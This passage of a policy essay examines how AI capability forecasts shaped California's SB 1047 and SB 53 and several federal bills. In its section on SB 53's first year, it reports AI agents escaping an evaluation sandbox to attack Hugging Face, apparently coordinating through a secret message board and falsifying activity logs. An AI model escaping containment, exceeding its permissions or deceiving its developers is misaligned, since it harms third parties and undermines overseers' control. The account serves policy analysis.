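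Kwon's prediction had no number or date either, and the veto made it impossible to check. In terms of the lead-time test, he was arguing about C, the cost of acting early, while the members of Congress were arguing about p. Both estimates deserved the same scrutiny, but in the debate over the veto, it was mostly the bill's supporters who were asked for empirical evidence.

### The veto and the missing analysis

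In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom set this standard himself. Courts would not have required such an analysis for most of the bill, since they let legislatures regulate an industry on little more than speculation.

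He then made a capability forecast without citing any evidence. Smaller, specialised models, he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. This was a good criticism of the $100 million threshold. Within four months, DeepSeek had succeeded cheaply with a base model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. This showed that a capable model could be built on a small budget, but not that the model was dangerous. If cheap models are dangerous too, however, the remedy is a wider law. Senator Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

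Newsom did not define a trajectory analysis. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that, when he announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other experts on one that would cover frontier models, "their capabilities and attendant risks". To be useful to a legislator, the analysis would have to start from repeated measurements of a dangerous capability, such as how much a model helps a novice with the steps towards a weapon, or how far it gets into a simulated company network. It would then project those measurements forward to give a range of dates instead of a single one, and compare that range with the time California needs to get a rule working.

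It would also estimate how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. That estimate would have been more useful to Newsom in judging where to set the threshold than anything in the bill or his veto message.

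Little of this evidence was public in 2024. METR did not publish its measurements of software tasks until March 2025, and the companies held the test results for their unreleased models. SB 1047 would have required the companies to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to publish redacted audit reports. These records and reports would have helped provide the evidence Newsom was asking for, though too late to inform the bill itself.

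### The working group's answer

Newsom's experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. They produced policy principles based on an "ethos of trust but verify". They did not project what AI would do and when, so in that sense the trajectory analysis was never delivered.

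The California Report on Frontier AI Policy loosened the governor's standard for evidence. It accepts predictions based on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage. It also says that if the people who speculate about the most extreme risks are right, which it considers uncertain, the consequences of doing nothing now are extremely serious.

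The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists could calculate roughly what a bomb would do before they tested one because they had a theory of fission, but no comparable theory predicts what a model trained with ten times more computation will be able to do. The group's own drafting process supports its position better. Between the March draft and the final version in June, the group found that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown, which meant that a legislature could learn a good deal in three months if someone was publishing test results.

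The group also examined tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which knew of harms from their products long before the public did. It used these examples to argue for requiring AI companies to disclose what they know and for protecting employees who speak up.

### How SB 53 changed the premise

Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow these recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Legislature kept the forecast in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) but stated it more tentatively. "There is concern", it wrote, that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The argument no longer depends on that concern being correct, only on the claim that the government will be better able to respond "in the event that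 advanced capabilities emerge" if companies have been reporting.

In SB 53, the Legislature also adopted the prediction about small models that Newsom had given as a reason for his veto. It acknowledged in one finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed "at that time". The Legislature thus used the forecast as a reason to leave part of the regulation for later.

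| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No state ban; a large company must follow its own published framework |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
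| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, within 72 hours | Mostly events that have caused death, injury or catastrophe, within 15 days |
| Largest penalty | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | An agency resets the compute thresholds every year | A department recommends changes to the Legislature every year |

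Without the $100 million minimum, falling computing prices can no longer remove a model from the law. But the revenue test exempts a well-funded company with a powerful model and few sales from most of the duties.

Much of SB 53 would be worth having even if AI never came close to causing a catastrophe. Developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions. They may not mislead the public about the model's risks or punish safety staff who report dangers. These duties produce information and impose little burden. Senator Wiener stressed in his summary of the law that it creates no new liability for harms.

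Other duties require the company to make the forecast itself. A large developer must say in its framework how it will recognise capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do when its tests find them, so each company writes its own capability trigger. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but not for writing an undemanding one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

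The duty to report incidents also rests on a prediction, because legislators had to decide in 2025 what the warning signs of a catastrophe would look like. They chose theft of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage. A fourth sign, which requires no victim, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but it counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

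### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and faced its first serious test that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally prevent it. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside and reached a machine with internet access. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

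The company did not have to report the attack to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Snow spoke before METR reported in late August that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which is arguably deception of the developer. The state would still have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the office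 has given no sign of changing its view.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill's list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, with no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could have replied that an attack on a platform for sharing models did not "demonstrably" raise the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. The claim that the bill would have prevented the attack is harder to support. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists as a sponsor of that bill, told Mission Local that audits under SB 1047 could have begun to deal with such incidents. But an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its protocol, and the protocol might not have anticipated agents that cooperate through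 a secret message board.

"It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," Wiener said of the people who had called his warnings science fiction. The record supports him on the capability. Less than two years after the veto, models broke out of a test and into another company without anyone telling them to. The record does not yet support the finding about weapons of mass destruction, and the attack fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the 2024 letter, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna said that regulation belongs at the federal level, an argument that does not depend on what the models can do.

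A spokesperson for Newsom answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's review clause requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider new evidence and prefer definitions that are simple, predictable and open to outside checking. But the clause does not require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Legislators can amend that definition at any time, and OpenAI's leaders now say they want a stronger law.

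The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents, starting from the same date. The first may contain very little if companies have had to report only events as severe as the law describes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. The US attorney general set up a group to contest state AI laws in January (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026), but its first known target was Colorado's AI Act, the only state law named in President Trump's order on the subject, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI has complained that California's training-data statute is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's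 *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). That complaint would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

California has since returned to independent audits, which SB 53 left out. Newsom had signed legislation on them by mid-September 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

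### How much evidence is enough

The veto is part of a wider debate about whether AI policy should wait for better evidence. Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025), several of whom, including Rishi Bommasani, had worked on the California report, argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should draw on scientific understanding and also speed up the production of evidence. To produce that evidence, they propose testing before release, disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers.

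The strongest argument for requiring evidence before regulating is that forecasts may be wrong. Researchers disagree about which AI risks are serious, so a legislature that acts on one group's forecast may burden the wrong companies and miss the real danger, and a rule is hard to remove once people depend on it. SB 1047's $100 million threshold, for example, rested on a plausible guess about where danger would come from and would have needed revision almost immediately. Requiring evidence also discourages companies from exaggerating their products, as von der Leyen's critics wanted.

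Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had answered earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in February, five months before the *Science* article. They accept that evidence is valuable but object that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose and fund much of the research, and harms that are familiar or easy to measure get studied first. A high bar for evidence therefore most delays rules against unprecedented harms and harms that only the companies can see. They add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to put off regulation.

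The two papers nearly agree on what to do first. Casper and his colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do it, many of which would fit easily into the *Science* article. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats the law as an attempt to escape this "evidence dilemma" by generating evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

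Under the lead-time test, such a law can be worthwhile when a stricter one is not. On the earlier invented numbers, a strict rule that costs 6 and averts half of a harm of 100 fails when p is 10%, because its expected benefit is only 5. Suppose that a reporting law costs 1 and reveals early whether the capability is coming. In the one case in ten where it is, the legislature passes the strict rule and gains 50 − 6, or 44. The average gain is 4.4, which exceeds the reporting law's cost of 1.

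The result depends on how likely the signs are to be detected under the law. If that chance is only 20%, the average gain falls to 0.88, which is less than the law's burden. The gain equals the burden when the chance is about 23%. SB 53 failed to capture the most important signal of its first year, although one miss is too few to estimate a rate. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

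The remaining dispute is over strict rules, such as a ban on releasing a model whose risks are unreasonable. The *Science* paper's concern about error is a strong objection to such a ban, because a mistaken one would do a lot of harm and may be hard to undo. It is a much weaker objection to requiring companies to tell the state when agents have escaped from a test. Such a report takes a company a few days' work, and legislators who demand proof of danger before requiring it are rejecting the easiest way to get that proof.

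## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

California could probably not have enforced SB 53 if Congress had adopted a proposal that House Republicans made in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed the law. They wanted to bar states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters and opponents of the ban both expected AI to advance very fast, and they drew opposite conclusions from it. (A 2026 proposal to halt the building of data centres, also known as a moratorium, is a different measure.)

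### From a think tank to a 99–1 vote

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that in May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back burdensome new AI mandates, both federal and state. A year later Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he was not sure what that meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

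Six days after that hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban by 29 votes to 24, along party lines, the National Law Review reported. The committee had attached the ban to President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on May 22 by 215 to 214. By then Republicans had exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

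Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who openly opposed the ban. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, with exceptions for children's online safety and for people's images and likenesses, then abandoned it within a day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the ban. The 99 included Cruz, who voted for removal once his compromise had failed, so the count overstates the opposition. The ban had been the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

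### The argument for the ban

Supporters relied on four premises, the last of which they often left unstated:

1. Very powerful AI is near.
2. The country that reaches it first gains a lasting advantage.
3. Differing state laws would slow American companies enough to matter.
4. Congress would write national rules before the absence of state rules did much harm.

On the first premise, Cruz told his committee that AI might be even more transformative than the internet, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing. Marc Bhargava, an investor at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, told a House subcommittee on May 21 that models change every three to six months, so a company that falls behind by a few months is a long way behind. His testimony is in the official hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*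 (2026).

Cruz also stated the second premise: "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order." He later said losing the race to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

The third premise came mainly from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's task force on AI. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of 2025. Obernolte said that big companies could cope with a thousand state laws but two innovators in a garage could not.

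Obernolte also argued that Congress should act before the states did. He said the states had passed privacy laws first, felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and were now the main opponents of a single national privacy law. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which state laws, rather than a technology, become hard to change.

### The same speed, the opposite conclusion

Opponents of the ban used almost the same timescale as Bhargava. Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington State, told the House hearing, "Three months is a long time, 10 years is an infinity". Yvette Clarke of New York called the ban "wildly irresponsible given the rapid pace of technological advancement".

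Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in a *New York Times* article on June 5. He wrote that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year ban. He believed that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years" and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The second half of that forecast matters more to his conclusion than the first. A ten-year ban would do little harm if legislators knew what AI would do by 2035, because they could write the right exceptions at the start, or if they knew that AI would change little. A long commitment is dangerous when the range of possible outcomes is wide, and Amodei's two-year date could turn out wrong without narrowing that range much.

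He accepted much of the case for the ban. He called the motives behind it "understandable", including the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws, but thought it "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He proposed a federal standard requiring AI companies to disclose how they test for and reduce risks, which could then override state laws. Anthropic already published much of this information, so the standard would have burdened it less than some of its competitors. But his objection to binding legislators for ten years does not depend on his motives, and Schrier and Clarke, who did not sell AI, made it before he did.

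### A forecast about Congress

Both sides expected AI to advance quickly, so their disagreement had to come from another premise. Obernolte and most of his critics disagreed about the fourth, which concerned what Congress would do while the ban was in force.

Obernolte said at the House hearing that "no one wants this to be 10 years." He hoped for "months, not years", and saw the ban as a way to get everyone to negotiate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed with him that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she thought the ban would give Congress "another disincentive" to act in time. On the day of the vote, Blackburn told the Senate that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," according to the IAPP.

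Even with the same forecast about AI, the risk from the ban depends heavily on how likely Congress is to replace it. Suppose everyone agrees that each year brings a 10% chance of a new AI harm that existing law cannot handle and a new state law could. If Congress has a 50% chance each year of replacing the ban with national rules, the chance that such a harm appears while the ban is in force is about 18%. If Congress has only a 5% chance each year, the chance of such a harm during the ban is about 55%.

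Congress's record supported those who doubted that it would pass a national law. It had tried for years to pass a general privacy law, and Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, acknowledged that the leaders of both parties had blocked one. Obernolte's theory of pressure also had a weakness. Differing state laws give companies that dislike regulation a reason to bargain for a national law, but a ban would have given them what they wanted and left them little reason to bargain.

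Cruz and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent, but it supports their opponents' case at least as much. Cruz described it as a ten-year moratorium, but Congress enacted it for three years, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. A temporary ban on state action can therefore last far longer than its first deadline. The act was also much narrower than the proposed AI ban, since it stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for tax. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, added that Congress had often passed early internet laws only after concrete conflicts appeared.

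The fourth premise does not explain every supporter's position. Thierer's original proposal would also have restrained new federal mandates, so he would have been reasonably satisfied if Congress had done nothing. He argued that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already covered most harms from AI, and Obernolte pointed out that the ban would leave such general laws in force. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, answered that victims would have to rely on slow and costly lawsuits, and that some harms cannot be repaired. Her example was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. A better AI forecast would do little to settle this dispute, because it is about how well courts work.

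### What the evidence for a race showed

Witnesses described a race in which the United States was far ahead of China in investment and output but only slightly ahead in model quality. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the House subcommittee that private AI investment in 2024 was 12 times greater in the United States than in China, and that the United States had produced 40 leading models to China's 15. Bhargava said that many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there", though he did not explain how he had measured this.

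This is decent evidence that China was close, but it barely supports the second premise, that the winner's advantage would last, and may even count against it. Bhargava also said that much Chinese innovation copied existing American technology, and a lead does not sound permanent if a rival can copy the technology within months. Supporters could reply that a small lead will grow once AI does most of the research on better AI. That would make the premise much stronger, but it requires another forecast. It also widens the range of possible outcomes, which was already why opponents were unwilling to commit for ten years.

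The witnesses also disagreed about what winning the AI race meant. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the main factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Rules can help win customers, which is a different goal from building the first very powerful system. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, argued that requiring companies to show their systems were safe would speed adoption by giving the public confidence.

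Supporters mostly cited Europe as evidence that regulation slows a country down. Cruz said the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50% larger. He credited the gap to technology and "the shale revolution", but shale gas and oil production had nothing to do with light regulation of the internet. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the full House committee, said the economies were the same size in 2008. If he was right, the gap opened more than a decade after the internet laws Cruz praised, and some of it is due to the euro's later fall against the dollar.

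Trahan offered other causes: American spending on basic research, immigration by skilled founders and lenient bankruptcy law. Bhargava, who supported a single national framework, largely agreed with her. He said that regulation had hurt European companies he had invested in, one of which waited more than a year for a response to an audit, but that "a plethora of factors" had held Europe back. China is also an awkward example for supporters, because the country they warned was about to overtake America was itself regulating AI at the national level. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, noted that it had issued rules for generative AI in 2023, with exemptions for research that does not serve the public.

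The figure of a thousand bills also overstated the burden. States adopted far fewer measures, about 100 across 38 states in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Kak said that about half of the proposed legislation concerned deepfakes, which would affect few start-ups building accounting software. A hundred measures can still be expensive for a small company, but the witnesses offered more evidence of that cost from Europe than from the states. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law and later supported a moratorium because he feared the law's complexity, but he preferred a pause of two to four years, according to Hendrix.

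### The executive order and the shorter bans

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Congress left the ban out of that year's defence bill as well (*Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, 2026), and Trump turned to an executive order.

In the White House's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He relied on the phrase "by definition" rather than showing how far the laws actually conflicted. He told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also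 asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court stopped them.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had disagreed sharply a year earlier, published a draft bill together. For three years it would override state laws on the development of AI models, but not those on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

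Neither had become less worried about speed. Trahan said the threats from AI were "here and growing by the day". The draft changed the premise about Congress, since federal rules would take effect with the override instead of at some later date. In the worked example, a three-year limit also cuts the pessimist's risk from 55% to about 26%, before counting any protection from the new rules.

Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the override a "generational mistake". He objected that it would turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, preventing states from dealing with new harms from a fast-moving technology. His argument is weaker against a three-year override than it was against a ten-year one, but Congress could renew the override, as it did the internet tax moratorium.

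By September, Senate negotiators were offering more in exchange for overriding state laws. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had passed neither draft by early December 2026. It had already taken longer than the "months, not years" Obernolte had hoped for, though the ban that was supposed to hurry it never took effect.

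### Trump at the United Nations

Trump restated the race premise on September 22, 2026, during his visit to the UN General Assembly. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He did not say what the winner would gain or for how long, though these parts of the premise most needed evidence.

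The remark about China also conflicts with one of his own forecasts. Before signing the executive order, Trump wrote that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted by ASIS International). Ten months later there was still no federal standard, California was enforcing SB 53, and by his account China was far behind. The forecast had no date, so it could still come true, and the threat of federal lawsuits may have discouraged some states from passing laws.

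A large lead also weakens the argument for avoiding rules, because a country far ahead can accept some delay without losing its lead. In 2025 supporters of the ban stressed that China was close behind. Trump now claimed a wide lead and still rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

In the same speech, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone, saying they came from the same people who had predicted "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming". According to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, he was referring to a 2018 UN report on the danger of passing 1.5°C of warming in the long term. He turned that forecast about temperature into one about extinction, then rejected it. He was not similarly sceptical of the forecast that someone will build superintelligence.

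The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the same prospect seriously and proposed a law to ban it.

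## Forecasts in the 2026 bills of Congress on data centers and superintelligence

On March 25, 2026, six months before he proposed to ban superintelligence, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop companies from building AI data centres until Congress passes further laws. It went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The bill opens with two findings, both mainly lists of what well-known people have said.

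In the first finding, Congress would state that experts and industry leaders "have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Ten examples follow, some of which are not predictions about what AI will be able to do.

| Kind of statement | Person | What the bill attributes to him |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a date | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1 to 5 years |
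| | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work in 12 to 18 months |
| | Jim Farley, Ford | AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade |
| | Bill Gates | Over the next decade, humans "won't be needed for most things" |
| Prediction with no date | Elon Musk | AI and robots will replace all jobs |
| | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The AI revolution will be 10 times bigger and 10 times faster than the industrial revolution |
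| Probability with no date | Geoffrey Hinton | A 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" |
| Not a prediction of capability | Jeff Bezos | Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots |
| | Larry Ellison | Constant AI surveillance will keep citizens "on their best behavior" |
| | Mark Zuckerberg | He is building a data centre the size of Manhattan |

Even the predictions with a timeframe are hard to check, because the drafters do not say when they were made. Suleyman's "next 12 to 18 months" has no stated starting point, but would end between March and September 2027 if counted from the bill's introduction. For Farley and Gates, the drafters give the decade in their own words, not as part of the quotations. The drafters could easily have supplied dates, since they give a year for almost every statement in the second finding.

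Congress would be finding only that these people said these things. The finding would remain true even if the period in Suleyman's forecast ended with accountants still at work. This hardly matters in court, where judges require almost no evidence to uphold an ordinary economic regulation, but it matters to a legislator deciding how to vote. The list shows that alarm is common among prominent people, but not that any of them has good grounds for it.

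The drafters also give the personal fortunes of five of the ten men, starting with Musk's $826.6 billion, presumably to show that even people who profit from AI expect it to be disruptive. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen, by contrast, dismissed executives' forecasts as marketing. Their view is usually the better one for predictions about jobs, because the claim that AI will replace staff helps sell it to employers. Their objection applies less to Farley, whose company buys AI, and hardly at all to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

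The second finding distorts some of its own evidence. The drafters begin it by writing that experts and company heads "have called for regulation and reasonable pauses". But Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei attached a similar condition about other countries. The drafters quote both conditions, then propose a halt that would bind the United States whatever anyone else did. They would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would pressure those countries but is not the agreement the two men had in mind.

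### Predictions about jobs

Sanders left his own job forecast out of the bill. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is the senior minority member, reported that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got this figure by having ChatGPT judge, from descriptions of the work, how much of each occupation machines could take over. The total included the jobs of 89% of fast-food workers, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers.

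A chatbot answering such a question draws on what people have written about automation, and it has no record of forecasting employment that a legislator could check. Its answer is also about what machines could do, and employers may keep workers they could replace because the machine costs too much or customers dislike it. The estimate may help identify occupations to watch, but the total of 100 million should carry very little weight.

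If the losses came evenly, about 10 million jobs would disappear in the first year. But they could be uneven, so one year with few losses would not refute the HELP staff's estimate. The estimate could also prove wrong even if Amodei's prediction came true, because he was speaking of entry-level office work, whereas the HELP staff counted fast-food workers among the most exposed.

### What a halt to construction would do

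The moratorium would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and most other large sites with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. It would stop construction and upgrades, including those already under way, but existing data centres would keep running. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same machines could do eight times as much AI work after two years, though a shortage of computing would probably also slow the research behind these gains. A halt would therefore have little effect on whether Suleyman's forecast comes true, and more effect on the outcomes of forecasts that look ten years ahead.

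To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws providing for federal review of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and protection against higher electricity bills and environmental harm. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. None of these conditions depends on what AI can do, so construction would remain illegal until Congress passed the required laws, whether or not the forecasts in the findings came true.

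Like the ten-year ban on state laws, the moratorium therefore relies on Congress to legislate later. Companies that want to build data centers would have a strong reason to bargain, which they would not have had under Obernolte's ban. But legislators who dislike AI could let the halt continue.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who announced the bill with Sanders, argued mostly from present harms. She cited surveillance by the immigration agency ICE, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Rising electric bills are a good reason to regulate data centers, and more than 100 communities had already adopted local moratoriums. Deepfakes are a poor reason for a moratorium, because existing data centers can already produce many of them.

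### The ban and its definitions

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a lower bar, which the sponsors changed in September. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the version introduced on September 23 requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

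The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these punishments to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

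Existing models might meet the main definition, depending on which people and tasks a court used for comparison. Several models would probably qualify now if compared with an average adult answering written questions. Epoch AI's results suggest that they would not qualify if compared with professionals doing their own jobs, since no model met Epoch AI's standard on any task. The earlier wording, "match or exceed" across a "broad range", would have made it easier to argue that the ban already applied.

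A separate clause makes this question much less important. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

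The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading models would be illegal on the day the bill took effect. The sponsors could reply that companies could alter existing models instead of destroying them, since the new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But the ability to write good research code also makes these models useful to paying customers, and it may be impossible to remove the danger without removing that usefulness.

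The words "could lead to" make a capability forecast part of a criminal definition. The bill would outlaw each listed trait because its drafters predict that the trait leads to superintelligence, and prosecutors would not have to show that it had done so or probably would. Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weak on its own, since governments also forbid people to keep dangerous pathogens at home. A stronger objection is that "greatly accelerate" has no obvious test, whereas a biologist can check whether a flask contains smallpox. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who misjudged the phrase could go to prison.

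### Arguing from the Hugging Face attack

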